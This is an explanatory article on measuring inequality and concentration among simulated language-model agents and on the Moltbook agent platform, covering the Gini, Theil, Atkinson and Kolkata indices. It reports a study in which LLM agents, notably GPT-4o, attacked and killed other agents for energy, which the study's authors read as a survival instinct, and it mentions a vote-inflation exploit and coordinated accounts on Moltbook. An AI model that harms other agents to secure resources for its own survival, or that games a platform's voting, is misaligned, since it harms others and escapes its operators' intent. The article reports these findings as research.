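# Measuring inequality and concentration of resources among simulated language-model agents

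## What is measured: holdings, inequality, concentration and power

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a text-predicting neural network like the one behind ChatGPT, to read a description of its situation and choose an action, usually over many rounds. Researchers put groups of these agents into simulated economies, where they gather, trade or share a countable resource such as money, energy or credits. At the end of a run, the researchers compare the agents' holdings (the amount each one has, or has received), often using a single number. A common choice is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent holds the same amount and close to 1 when one agent among many holds everything.

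### How a simulated economy runs

Ordinary software runs the economy, and the language model chooses the agents' actions. At the start of a round, the software gives the model a description of the world as one agent can see it, covering the agent's holdings, its surroundings and what has recently happened to it. The model replies with an action. The software checks the reply against the rules, carries out any transfer, and records the new balances in a ledger, a table of how much each agent holds in each round. The next round starts from those balances. Inequality measures are calculated from the ledger.

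In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami print one such turn in full. An agent named Agent0 had survived 20 rounds in a world of 24 agents and held 343 units of energy. Its prompt (the text the model receives) gave the relative positions of ten energy sources and four other agents, and the notes Agent0 had written to itself over the previous three rounds. The model wrote a short summary and some reasoning, then filled in a form, choosing to stay in place, share nothing, attack nobody and send a message to its neighbours. Staying uses 1 unit of energy and sending a message uses another, so Agent0 should start the next round with 341 units unless a neighbour gives it energy or attacks it.

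### Sugarscape and its rich agents

That study's setting comes from Sugarscape, a much older simulation without language models, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell of the Brookings Institution described in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. Its agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around, so an agent that walks off the right side reappears on the left. The grid has two hills of sugar, where a cell can hold up to 4 units, with a poorer valley between them and a sugarless desert around them.

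Agents differ in two fixed traits. Vision is how many cells an agent can see to the north, south, east and west. Metabolism is how much sugar it burns in each round. In the version that Epstein and Axtell used to study wealth, as Izquierdo, Izquierdo, Galán and colleagues (2009) describe it in *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape*, there are 250 agents. The program draws each agent's vision from 1 to 6 cells, its metabolism from 1 to 4 units, its starting sugar from 5 to 25 units and its maximum age from 60 to 100 rounds, with every value in the range equally likely. A round then goes as follows:

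1. Each cell regrows one unit of sugar, up to its capacity.
2. The agents move one at a time, in random order. Each finds the unoccupied cell with the most sugar within its vision (the nearest one, if several tie), goes there and takes all the sugar. An agent's own cell counts as a candidate, so it may stay where it is.
3. The program adds the harvest to the agent's store and subtracts its metabolism. An agent with nothing left dies.
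4. A new agent, with freshly drawn traits and a random location, replaces each agent that has died of hunger or old age.

Wealth becomes unequal in this version even though it has no trade, theft or inheritance. In a 500-round rerun reported in *Wealth Inequality*, a chapter of an online textbook from Runestone Academy, the poorest quarter of agents held about 10 units or less, the median agent held about 20, the richest quarter held more than about 40, and the richest agent held over 150. According to Peterson's *The Gods of Sugarscape* (1996), the rich agents had long sight and a low metabolism and had also lived a long time. Some short-sighted agents with low metabolisms gathered just enough to survive at the edge of the desert and never saw the richer cells beyond their range of sight.

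Epstein and Axtell described the change with the Gini coefficient. Under the published rules, starting holdings are whole numbers drawn evenly from 5 to 25, which works out to a coefficient of about 0.23. The textbook's quartiles allow a rough estimate for the end of the run. If holdings are spread evenly within each of the three lower quarters, and the richest quarter averages between 60 and 75 units, the coefficient is between 0.45 and 0.5, about twice its starting value.

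The unequal start does not produce this inequality. Isaac (2024), in the lecture *Sugarscape*, gives every agent the same 15 units at the outset and notes that the choice of endowment has little effect on the outcome. Izquierdo and colleagues prove that the long-run wealth distribution does not depend on where the model starts, because the model can reach any state from any other and does not get stuck in a repeating cycle. The textbook chapter explains that the distribution never reaches a steady state if agents can die only of hunger, but with lifespans of 60 to 100 rounds it changes little after about round 200.

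The skew in wealth looks solid. Epstein told Tyson (1997), for *Artificial Societies*, that it appeared in run after run, under many variations of the rules and the environment, and other people's versions of the program produce it too. In Modeling Commons' *Sugarscape 3 Wealth Distribution*, for instance, only a minority of agents end up with more than the average. Exact values are harder to verify. Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2023), who rebuilt the whole program in *Replacing Sugarscape*, report that the original documentation is too incomplete to show the initial configuration behind any particular result. They also found no seed (the random starting value of a run) that reproduced Epstein and Axtell's finding that trade and lending let the landscape support 10 to 25 per cent more agents. Epstein and Axtell's further claim that trade skews wealth even more comes from the same set of trading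 experiments, so it deserves more caution than the basic skew.

The book also reports that income, meaning what an agent harvests in a round less its metabolism, was much less skewed than accumulated sugar. The same agents in the same run therefore look fairly equal or very unequal, depending on whether an index uses income or accumulated sugar.

### When a language model replaces the rule

Masumori and Ikegami kept the grid and the agents' need for energy but removed the movement rule. Their grid is 30 by 30 cells. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and producing offspring uses 150. An agent that steps onto an energy source gains 50 units and the source disappears, but sources regenerate over time. Agents can also give energy to others in view or attack them, and the prompt describes an attack as a way to kill another agent and get its energy. The prompt lists these options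 and their energy use but gives the agent no goal.

Agent0's turn shows how differently a language model can behave from a Sugarscape agent. Two of the ten sources in Agent0's list were two cells away, one due east and one due west. Reaching either would have used 4 units and brought in 50. Agent0, which held 343 units, stayed where it was. A Sugarscape agent on an empty cell with the same view would have moved at once, because its rule requires it to.

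In Sugarscape, the landscape and the agents' traits determine the wealth distribution, apart from chance. Here the distribution also depends on which model makes the agents' choices and how the prompt describes those choices. In runs of 1,000 rounds with at most 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared energy often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce frequently and shared very little. These behaviors affect energy holdings differently. Sharing moves energy from one living agent to another, and killing an agent transfers its energy to the attacker. Reproduction takes 150 units from the parent, so an agent with 160 units that has a child drops to 10. A snapshot taken then would place a successful parent among the poorest agents on the grid.

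Wording had its clearest effect in a harsher test. Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of more, so an agent that stayed still would last about 20 rounds. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, but only 16.7 per cent when the prompt included a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked in half of the trials under either wording, and GPT-4.1 never attacked. The samples are small. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, and the reported standard deviations fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five trials without the added sentence and one with it. The eight models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

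Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as signs of a survival instinct picked up from human writing. Measuring holdings doesn't require so strong a claim, and the agents may attack simply because their prompt presents killing as a source of energy. Either way, a Gini coefficient from such a run would describe a particular model under a particular prompt. The study reports rates of attacking and sharing, but no index of inequality.

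Measured inequality also depends on small details of the rules. In the paper's main text, agents die when their energy reaches zero, but in the prompt they die only when it falls below zero. The prompt's rule raises measured inequality because it keeps agents with exactly zero energy in the calculation that the other rule would exclude.

### The Lorenz curve

Before reducing a ledger to one figure it helps to look at the whole distribution, and the standard picture is the Lorenz curve. To draw it, one ranks the agents from poorest to richest and asks what share of the total the poorest fifth holds, then the poorest two fifths, and so on up to everyone. Take five agents who hold 200 units of energy between them:

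| Agent | Energy held | Share of total | Fraction of agents, counting from the poorest | Their combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 20 | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| C | 30 | 15% | 60% | 30% |
| D | 60 | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| E | 80 | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns give the points on the curve, which are joined by straight lines. The curve starts at zero, passes through 5 per cent at the poorest fifth of the agents and 15 per cent at the poorest two fifths, and ends at 100 per cent. If the five agents had held 40 units each, the poorest fifth would have owned a fifth of the energy, the poorest two fifths would have owned two fifths, and the curve would have been a straight diagonal. Unequal holdings put the curve below that diagonal. If agent E owned everything, the curve would stay at zero up to 80 per cent of the agents and then rise in a straight line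 to 100 per cent. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve, and is 0.36 for these five agents.

The curve omits which agent holds each balance, so it would be unchanged if A and E swapped balances. It also omits the number of agents, because the horizontal axis shows fractions of the population.

### Inequality, concentration and power

Inequality is how far holdings depart from equal shares among a given set of agents, and the Lorenz curve describes it completely. Concentration is how much of the total lies with a few agents. Changing the number of agents can change one without changing the other, although people use the two words almost interchangeably. If each of the five agents above is duplicated, so that two agents have 10 units, two have 20, and so on, the Lorenz curve stays the same and the Gini coefficient is still 0.36. The richest agent's share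 of the energy, however, falls from 40 per cent to 20. Similarly, two agents with half of the total each are perfectly equal, but the resource is highly concentrated. Researchers measure concentration by the share of the richest few or by the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares.

Power over other agents is the ability to change what they get or can do, whether or not an agent uses it. Measures of holdings do not capture this ability. In the two-agent test, each agent began with 20 units, so the Gini coefficient was 0, but each could kill the other. GPT-4o agents usually did so, while GPT-4.1 agents had the same option and never took it. If an experimenter disabled the attack action for one agent, both would still hold 20 units, but only that agent's survival would depend on the other's choices. If the armed agent then killed the other, it would be the only one left, and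 the Gini coefficient among living agents would still be 0.

This is why one number cannot answer all three questions. The Gini coefficient is the same for the five agents and their doubled version, even though the largest share has halved. A Herfindahl index falls when the group is doubled, but it could fall by the same amount if the holdings of a fixed group became more equal. Both indices, like any other computed only from the balances, give two economies with identical holdings the same score, regardless of what one agent in the second can do to the rest. A composite score with an extra term for power would distinguish those two economies. But a reader who saw it rise could not tell whether holdings had become more unequal, some holders had died, or one agent had gained the means to kill the others.

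## Deciding which resource to count and who holds it

An inequality index is calculated from a list of numbers, one for each holder, so a researcher must first decide which resource to count and who counts as a holder. The resource could be something such as energy, cash, income or votes. The holders could be every agent that ever took part, only the survivors, or the people behind the accounts. These choices can change the result substantially. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a single set of records gives Gini coefficients from about 0.4 to 0.99.

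### Choosing the resource

A stock is what an agent holds at one moment, and a flow is what it receives over a period. Stocks are often more unequal than flows, as with sugar and income in Sugarscape, because an agent with a small advantage in every round accumulates a large stock. Flows can also be more unequal. If two agents take turns earning 10 credits, the Gini coefficient of income is 0.5 in every round but 0 over any two consecutive rounds, so a measure of inequality in a flow needs a stated period.

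An agent's total payoff is everything it has earned, whereas its balance subtracts what it has spent. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, a parent left with little energy after reproducing could still rank among the highest by total energy gathered.

Social platforms often have no money to count, so researchers count activity (the posts and comments an agent writes) or attention (the votes and replies it receives). It is doubtful that activity is a resource an agent holds. A high Gini coefficient for posts means that a few agents wrote most of them, but those agents may gain nothing from doing so.

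When agents pay tax, what they earn differs from what they keep. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes AITRAP, a platform where 22 language-model agents earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. An agent pays 25 per cent tax on its first 200 credits of the day, 50 per cent on the next 200 and 75 per cent on anything more. If two agents earn 100 and 600 credits in a day, they keep 75 and 300, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.36 before tax to 0.30 after. The platform later refunds 90 per cent of the tax on a contribution when an agent first builds on it, so a contributor's after-tax total can rise on a day when it contributes nothing. The Gini coefficient on AITRAP also depends on which quantity is counted, and is about 0.58 for activity scores and 0.745 for the number of steps contributed.

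### Agents with nothing

Suppose ten agents start a simulation and four die with nothing. The six survivors hold 5, 10, 10, 20, 25 and 30 units, or 100 in total. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference in holdings across all ordered pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself, divided by twice the mean holding.

| | Survivors only | All ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 36 | 100 |
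| Sum of the differences | 360 | 1,160 |
| Average difference | 10 | 11.6 |
| Mean holding | 16.7 | 10 |
| Gini coefficient | 10 ÷ 33.3 = 0.30 | 11.6 ÷ 20 = 0.58 |

The coefficient nearly doubles even though no agent's holdings have changed. Most of the increase comes from the mean, which falls by 40% when the same 100 units are averaged over ten agents.

A simple rule connects the two results. Bartolucci and Bauermann (2026), in *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource*, show that if a fraction p₀ of the agents has nothing, then

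G(all agents) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × G(agents with something).

If 40 per cent of agents have nothing and the Gini coefficient among the others is 0.30, the coefficient for all agents is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.58. The coefficient for all agents is never lower than the fraction with nothing, so here it would be at least 0.4 even if the others held equal amounts.

Their own model, which contains no language models, shows how much the two figures can differ. Agents meet in random pairs, the poorer one pays the richer one, and an agent that reaches zero drops out for good. When the payment is proportional to the gap between the two, the coefficient among the remaining agents settles at 0.5. The coefficient for all the original agents keeps rising towards 1, because more and more of them have nothing. A researcher who left out the bankrupt agents would report stable inequality while more agents were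 going bankrupt.

In the two-agent survival test, counting a killed agent as a zero raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.5, the highest value two agents can produce.

Dead agents belong in the calculation if the question is how the economy affected all the agents that entered it, but not if the question is how resources are divided among the living. Reporting the number of dead agents along with the coefficient that includes or excludes them lets a reader calculate the other coefficient. Sugarscape's replacement rule partly hides the issue, because newcomers with little sugar replace the dead. If dead agents are included, zero is the right value for a stock, such as current wealth, but a measure of lifetime earnings should keep what they earned before they died.

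### One platform, many coefficients

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Several research groups downloaded its public records. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve days and 15,083 active accounts, meaning accounts that posted or commented at least once. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days and 6,159 active accounts. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) covers 47,379 active accounts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 days and 1.3 million posts, and also examines karma, the platform's reputation score.

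| What is counted | Accounts on the list | Gini coefficient | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | Accounts that posted | about 0.41 (derived below) | Price and colleagues |
| Posts | Active accounts | 0.601 | Price and colleagues |
| Posts and comments | Active accounts | 0.839 | Holtz |
| Posts and comments | Active accounts | 0.861 | Price and colleagues |
| Posts and comments | Active accounts | 0.942 | *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* |
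| Comments | Active accounts | 0.926 | Price and colleagues |
| Upvotes received | Active accounts | 0.992 | Price and colleagues |
| Upvotes received | Accounts in the 40-day records | 0.901 in the text, 0.931 in a caption | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Karma | Accounts in the 40-day records | 0.966 in the text, 0.935 in a caption | Zerhoudi and colleagues |

Much of the spread arises because accounts accumulate posts, comments and upvotes in different ways. In the twelve-day records, 67.6 per cent of the accounts that posted did so only once, and 1.5 per cent posted more than ten times. Comments are easier to mass-produce, since a script can leave thousands. Upvotes come from other accounts, and a single post can collect any number of them. The median was 9, the mean was 441, and the top 1 per cent of accounts received 97.0 per cent of all upvotes.

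The top accounts also differ between columns. One called FiverrClawOfficial ranks near the top for comments, with 2,480, but has no posts. The account with the most karma in the 40-day records, about 235,000, had posted four times. The measured concentration of attention also depends on what is counted. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, counted replies instead of upvotes and found that the top 10 per cent of agents received nearly half of them, making replies far less concentrated than upvotes.

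More than half of the published coefficient for posts, 0.601, comes from the share of accounts that never posted. Given how many accounts posted once, two to five times and so on, the coefficient among accounts that posted cannot be higher than about 0.43. The published figure must therefore include the roughly 4,900 accounts that only commented, each counted as a zero. These accounts make up 32.4 per cent of the list, and solving the rule above for the rest gives a coefficient of about 0.41.

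If the list included more inactive accounts, they would almost entirely determine the result. Moltbook claimed about 1.5 million registered agents, but Price and colleagues saw activity from only 1 per cent of them. If every silent account were counted as a zero, the Gini coefficient would be at least 0.99 for any resource, even if all the active accounts had posted equally often. The top 1 per cent would then be 15,000 accounts, or nearly every active one, and would hold almost everything by definition.

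The length of the records probably also accounts for part of the range from 0.839 to 0.942 for posts and comments together. Nearly half of the accounts in the twelve-day records (46.3 per cent) acted exactly once. A longer window leaves them at one action while persistent accounts keep adding to their totals. Silent accounts are hard to classify because they resemble dead agents but keep their upvotes and karma. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 per cent of accounts with at least five actions had stopped by the last two days of their records. Dropping those accounts would remove large holdings along with small ones.

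Upvotes accumulate over time, so counting them favours accounts that arrived early. The first quarter of accounts to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter received 1.9. Price and colleagues point out that late arrivals had less time to collect votes and that early accounts may have had other advantages, such as promotion by the platform. Counting upvotes per day would correct for the difference in time, but not for these other advantages.

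### What happens without the largest accounts

Price and colleagues tested whether a few accounts produced the 0.992 by removing the 16 with the most upvotes, which lowered the coefficient to 0.837. Removing the top 151 lowered it to 0.786. They conclude that inequality remains extreme without the elite. That is fair, but 151 is 1 per cent of all active accounts, so the list again includes accounts that only commented and could not receive upvotes on posts. Excluding those accounts lowers the 0.786 to about 0.68.

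The largest totals may not reflect attention. In the twelve-day records, the most upvoted post had 886,840 upvotes. In the 40-day records, which span the same twelve days, the highest count was 7,858, and all 1.3 million posts together had 3.2 million. The platform had either deleted the posts with huge totals or corrected their counts. A flaw in the voting system may explain those totals. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a post containing working code that exploited the flaw by sending 50 votes at once. The 40-day records are therefore the better guide to upvotes. They show the top 1 per cent of agents receiving 43.5 per cent of upvotes, less than half the earlier share.

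The early records also have large gaps. Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post, so they undercounted the busiest commenters. They had 20,040 posts from twelve days, while the archive that Zhang and colleagues used holds 137,485 from nine days. The twelve-day records therefore contain at most about 15 per cent of the platform's posts, and nobody knows how representative those posts are.

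### Accounts, operators and firms

All these figures treat each account as a separate holder. The security company Wiz, which had access to Moltbook's exposed database, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, or one owner for every 88 agents. Moltbook had no way to check that an account was an AI. For a time, anyone could also edit posts, so Wiz questioned the integrity of the votes and karma from that period.

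Merging accounts that belong to one operator can move the Gini coefficient in either direction. Eight accounts with 10 credits each have a coefficient of 0. If one operator runs four of them, there are five holders, with 40, 10, 10, 10 and 10 credits, and the coefficient is 0.30. If those five balances instead belong to five accounts, and one operator runs the four small ones, merging leaves two holders with 40 credits each, and the coefficient drops from 0.30 to 0. Concentration is more predictable, because merging can raise the share of the largest holders but never lower it. On AITRAP, treating some agents as one holder raises the top four's share of activity scores from 49.4 to 56.7 per cent.

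The clearest candidates for merging on Moltbook are four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that they wrote 32.4 per cent of all comments, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four. The timing is strong evidence of coordination, but their comments varied more in wording than other accounts' comments did, which Li accepts could mean several operators or one operator with many templates.

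The same names appear in the upvote data. Price and colleagues left out 16 posts with no recorded author, which had 2,035,507 upvotes in total. Three of the four highest-scoring posts that Zhang and colleagues list came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, with scores totaling 2,035,594. Because the totals are so close, the missing authors are very probably these three accounts. The accounts that remained in the analysis had about 4.4 million upvotes, judging by the averages for early and late arrivals. If one operator ran the three accounts, Price and colleagues left out a single holder with nearly a third of all upvotes.

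It is uncertain how common such groups are. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7 per cent of agents, including numbered names, duplicate posts and activity at the same times. Their count also includes agents that reply to themselves, which is weak evidence of shared ownership, and it would miss an operator who carefully varied names and timing.

It is also unclear how much of the activity came from language models acting on their own. The people who run the agents write the files that set the agents' beliefs and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026), and some give their agents more freedom than others. Li tried to detect direct human prompting from the timing of posts. Among accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent posted regularly enough to look automatic, and 54.8 per cent posted so irregularly that Li attributed the pattern to human influence. But Zerhoudi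 and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their records. Typical gaps between posts were under four minutes, which they took as a sign of automation. Irregular timing alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a person from a script that runs in bursts, and a Gini coefficient from Moltbook measures inequality among a mixture of models, scripts and people.

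Simulated economies avoid most of this because the experimenter knows who runs each agent. Ownership can still be ambiguous when firms hold cash, as in the Pokhara town economy covered later. Suppose five people have 20 credits each and one of them owns a firm with 80. The Gini coefficient is 0 if the firm's cash is ignored, 0.28 if the firm counts as a sixth holder and 0.36 if its cash belongs to the owner. The last option makes sense if the rules let the owner withdraw the money at will. Otherwise, it is better to treat the firm as a separate holder and note who controls its spending.

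### Questions to settle before computing

Poor choices usually leave traces in the data or the result, so a reader can look for them as well.

| Question | Sign of a poor answer |
|---|---|
| Which resource is the conclusion about? | The conclusion is about wealth, but the data are counts of posts. |
| Is it a stock or a flow, and over what period? | The richest agents are mostly the oldest ones. |
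| Does it include taxes and refunds? | An agent's total changes on days when it neither earns nor spends. |
| Which agents belong on the list? | The coefficient is barely above the share of agents with zero, or the published counts cannot reproduce it. |
| What happens to agents that die or leave? | Measured inequality drops straight after a wave of deaths. |
| Who controls each account? | Accounts with similar names act within seconds of one another. |
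| Who owns the money in firms? | Personal balances add up to less than the money in the economy. |
| Are the recorded holdings genuine? | The largest holdings are missing from later records of the same period. |

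## Computing and reading the Gini coefficient

After choosing the resource and the holders, a researcher needs only a few lines of arithmetic for the Gini coefficient. If n agents hold amounts x₁ to xₙ, with a total of S, then

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) ÷ (2nS).

This is the definition from the ten-agent example, written as a single fraction. The same five agents, with 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 units of energy, form ten distinct pairs. The poorest agent differs from the other four by a total of 150 units, the second from the three richer ones by 110, the third from the two above it by 80, and the fourth from the richest by 20. These differences add up to 360, or 720 when each pair is counted in both orders, so G = 720 ÷ (2 × 5 × 200) = 0.36.

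The Lorenz curve gives the same number. Its average heights over five strips, each 0.2 wide, are 0.025, 0.10, 0.225, 0.45 and 0.80, so the area under it is 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32. The area under the diagonal is 0.5. The Gini coefficient is twice the difference between these areas, or 2 × 0.18 = 0.36.

To see why the two methods always agree, number the agents from the poorest (rank 1) to the richest (rank n). The agent at rank i is the richer one in i − 1 pairs and the poorer one in n − i pairs, so its holding enters the sum of differences with the multiplier (i − 1) − (n − i), or 2i − n − 1. Hence

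G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ ÷ (nS).

Agent i's share of the total, xᵢ/S, raises the curve by half that share on average over the agent's own strip, and by the full share over the n − i strips to its right. Twice the area under the curve is therefore Σ (2n − 2i + 1) xᵢ ÷ (nS). Subtracting this from 1 gives the rank formula above, whose multipliers for five agents are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The rank formula is also quicker to program, because it needs one sort instead of a comparison of every pair.

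### Why one owner among four scores 0.75

In the rank formula, the richest agent has the largest multiplier, n − 1. The coefficient is therefore highest when that agent holds everything, and it then equals (n − 1)/n. This maximum is 0.5 for two agents and 0.75 for four, and it approaches 1 only in large groups.

Multiplying the coefficient by n/(n − 1) raises its maximum to 1 for a group of any size. This is equivalent to leaving out the pairs that match an agent with itself, which add nothing to the sum but still count in the average. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) credits this adjustment to Jasso (1979), Deltas (2003) and Davidson (2009).

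Three published values show how much the adjustment matters for simulated societies. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports an equality score of 0.551 for four agents sharing a pool that one of them can empty. The score is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so the coefficient is 0.449, or 60% of the maximum for four agents. Lei and Lei report a coefficient of about 0.58 for the activity scores of 22 agents on AITRAP. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a 26-week simulation of a Nepali town with 100 agents, in which the coefficient for the agents' money settled near 0.643.

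| Agents | What the researchers counted | Gini coefficient | Highest possible | Adjusted coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Payoffs (Borah) | 0.449 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 22 | Activity scores (Lei and Lei) | 0.58 | 0.955 | 0.61 |
| 100 | Money (Regmi and colleagues) | 0.643 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

Before the adjustment, the Gini coefficient is 0.13 higher for the society of 22 than for the society of four. Afterwards the gap is only 0.01. The table shows that group size alone could produce a difference of this kind, but it can't be used to rank the societies by fairness because the three studies count different things.

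Duplicating each of the five agents leaves the Lorenz curve unchanged but lowers the adjusted coefficient from 0.45 to 0.40. The unadjusted coefficient is therefore better for describing the Lorenz curve, while the adjusted version is better for measuring how close a group has come to having a single owner. Papers often call either one "Gini", so readers need the formula to know which was used.

A second reason to adjust the coefficient applies when the agents represent a larger population. Suppose the population's holdings follow an exponential distribution, in which larger holdings are progressively rarer. Its Gini coefficient is 0.5. If a program draws pairs of holdings at random from this distribution, their ordinary coefficient averages 0.25. The adjustment for n = 2 doubles each pair's coefficient, so the adjusted coefficient averages 0.5, matching the population.

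*Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (2025) shows that the sample coefficient has no bias for gamma distributions, a family that includes the exponential, but is too high on average when the population is a mixture of several gammas. A society whose agents run on two different language models could easily be such a mixture. For populations in which a few enormous holdings dominate, *Gini estimation under infinite variance* (2017) proposes a separate correction that depends on how heavy the tail is.

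Lei and Lei point out that the 22 agents are the whole population if the subject is AITRAP during those nine days, but a sample if the subject is how such platforms behave in general. They take the second view and estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 22 agents from the list, allowing the same agent to be drawn more than once, and recomputes the coefficient each time. The resulting interval, 0.41 to 0.72, is far wider than any of the gaps in the table.

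### Which changes move the coefficient

The formula makes the coefficient anonymous, so it stays the same if agents swap balances, and scale-invariant, so it stays the same if every balance grows or shrinks in the same proportion. Scale invariance lets researchers compare an economy that uses credits with one that uses rupees. It also means that the coefficient does not change if every agent loses 90 per cent of its holdings.

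Adding the same amount to every balance lowers the Gini coefficient. If each of the five agents receives 40 units, the gaps between them stay the same, but the mean doubles and the coefficient halves to 0.18. A flat grant therefore looks strongly equalizing even though it narrows none of the gaps.

The third property, the transfer principle, is that moving resources from a richer agent to a poorer one must lower the index, provided the poorer one does not become the richer of the two. By the rank formula, if t units move from rank i to rank j and no agent's rank changes, the coefficient falls by exactly 2(i − j)t/(nS). Moving five units from the richest of the five agents to the poorest, across four ranks, lowers it by 0.04. Moving five units across one rank, either from the agent with 60 to the agent with 30 or from the agent with 80 to the agent with 60, lowers it by 0.01.

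The effect of a small transfer on the Gini coefficient depends on how many ranks separate the two agents, not on the gap between their holdings. In a society of 100 agents where 41 hold between 50 and 60 credits, a tiny transfer from the richest of these 41 to the poorest crosses 40 ranks. The same transfer from an agent with 1,000 credits to the next richest, with 500, crosses one rank and has a fortieth of the effect. The Gini coefficient is most sensitive to the middle of the distribution only when agents cluster there, as they usually do.

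Transfers also explain how two quite different economies can have the same Gini coefficient. If one transfer narrows a gap near the bottom and another of the same size widens a gap near the top over the same number of ranks, their effects on the coefficient cancel. The poorest agents and the richest agent now have larger shares, so the new Lorenz curve starts above the old one and ends below it. The curves cross, but the area between each curve and the diagonal is the same.

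If two Lorenz curves do not cross, every index that has the three properties above and stays the same when all agents are duplicated will rank the same economy as more equal. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the index, so a researcher who reports only one index has in effect chosen whether to give more weight to the bottom or the top of the distribution.

### Debts and empty accounts

Everything so far assumes that no agent owes more than it owns. If one agent has 100 credits and another is 90 in debt, their total is 10 and the formula gives 9.5, although the maximum for two agents is 0.5 when neither is in debt. With a debt of 100, the total is zero and the coefficient is undefined. With a debt of 110, it is −10.5. When the total is near zero, small changes in it can change the coefficient greatly, even though the gap between the agents hardly changes.

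An economy with no debts has a milder version of this problem when it runs out of resources, because the formula then divides zero by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids this by adding a small positive constant to the mean in the denominator, so the coefficient is 0, or perfect equality, when every agent has nothing. The constant barely changes the coefficient when the mean is much larger than the constant, but halves it when the two are equal. It does not help with debts, because a slightly negative mean can still cancel the constant.

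For agents that can borrow, it is safer to report assets and debts separately, or to give the average difference in credits without dividing by the mean.

### What the Theil, Atkinson and Kolkata indices add

The Theil index can separate inequality between groups from inequality within them. With μ for the mean holding,

T = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ) ln(xᵢ/μ),

where an agent with nothing contributes zero. The index is 0 for equal holdings and ln n for a single owner. For the five agents it is 0.217, against a maximum of 1.61.

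Suppose the three poorest agents run on one language model and the two richest on another. The first group holds 30 per cent of the energy, with a mean of 20, and the second holds 70 per cent, with a mean of 70. The between-group part of the Theil index T is 0.3 × ln(20/40) + 0.7 × ln(70/40) = 0.184. The rest, 0.033, is the sum of the groups' own Theil indices, each weighted by the group's share of the energy. The choice of model therefore accounts for about 85 per cent of the inequality in this example. The Gini coefficient doesn't split as cleanly when the groups' holdings overlap, because the overall ranks of agents in one group then depend on the holdings in the other.

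Atkinson's index makes the weight on poor agents an open choice. The researcher picks a number a above zero, called inequality aversion, and computes

A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^(1 − a)]^(1/(1 − a)).

At a = 1 the formula becomes 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. The five agents score 0.11 at a = 0.5, 0.22 at a = 1 and 0.41 at a = 2. A score of 0.22 means that, by the chosen standard, 78 per cent of the energy shared equally would be as good as the present distribution. When the Lorenz curves of two economies cross, raising a shows whether their ranking changes as the poorest agents count for more. For any a of 1 or more, however, a single agent with zero energy puts the score at 1 whatever the others hold, so one dead agent makes the index useless.

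The Kolkata index is easier to explain than any of these. Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Normalized fractional Hirsch Index and Modified Pareto Law*, date it to 2014. It is the number k at which the Lorenz curve satisfies L(k) = 1 − k, which means that the richest 1 − k of the agents hold a fraction k of the total. It is 0.5 when holdings are equal and approaches 1 as they become more concentrated, and k = 0.80 corresponds to the 80–20 rule. For the five agents, interpolating between the points of the curve gives k = 0.64, so the richest 36 per cent hold 64 per cent of the total.

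Ghosh and Chakrabarti find that the Gini and Kolkata indices are both near 0.86 for the citations of successful scientists. *Exploring the impact of multi-agent wealth exchange model on inequality reduction* (Banerjee, 2025) uses a random-exchange model in which 100 agents repeatedly pool and divide their wealth in small groups. Both indices fall steadily as the groups grow from two agents to six.

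But k describes only one point on the curve. A transfer between two poor agents, or between two rich ones, can leave k unchanged, so it obeys the transfer principle only weakly. It can also mislead in small groups, because its maximum for n agents is n/(n + 1). If one of four agents owns everything, k is exactly 0.80, which a reader could mistake for an ordinary 80–20 economy.

### Payoff equality in shared-resource games

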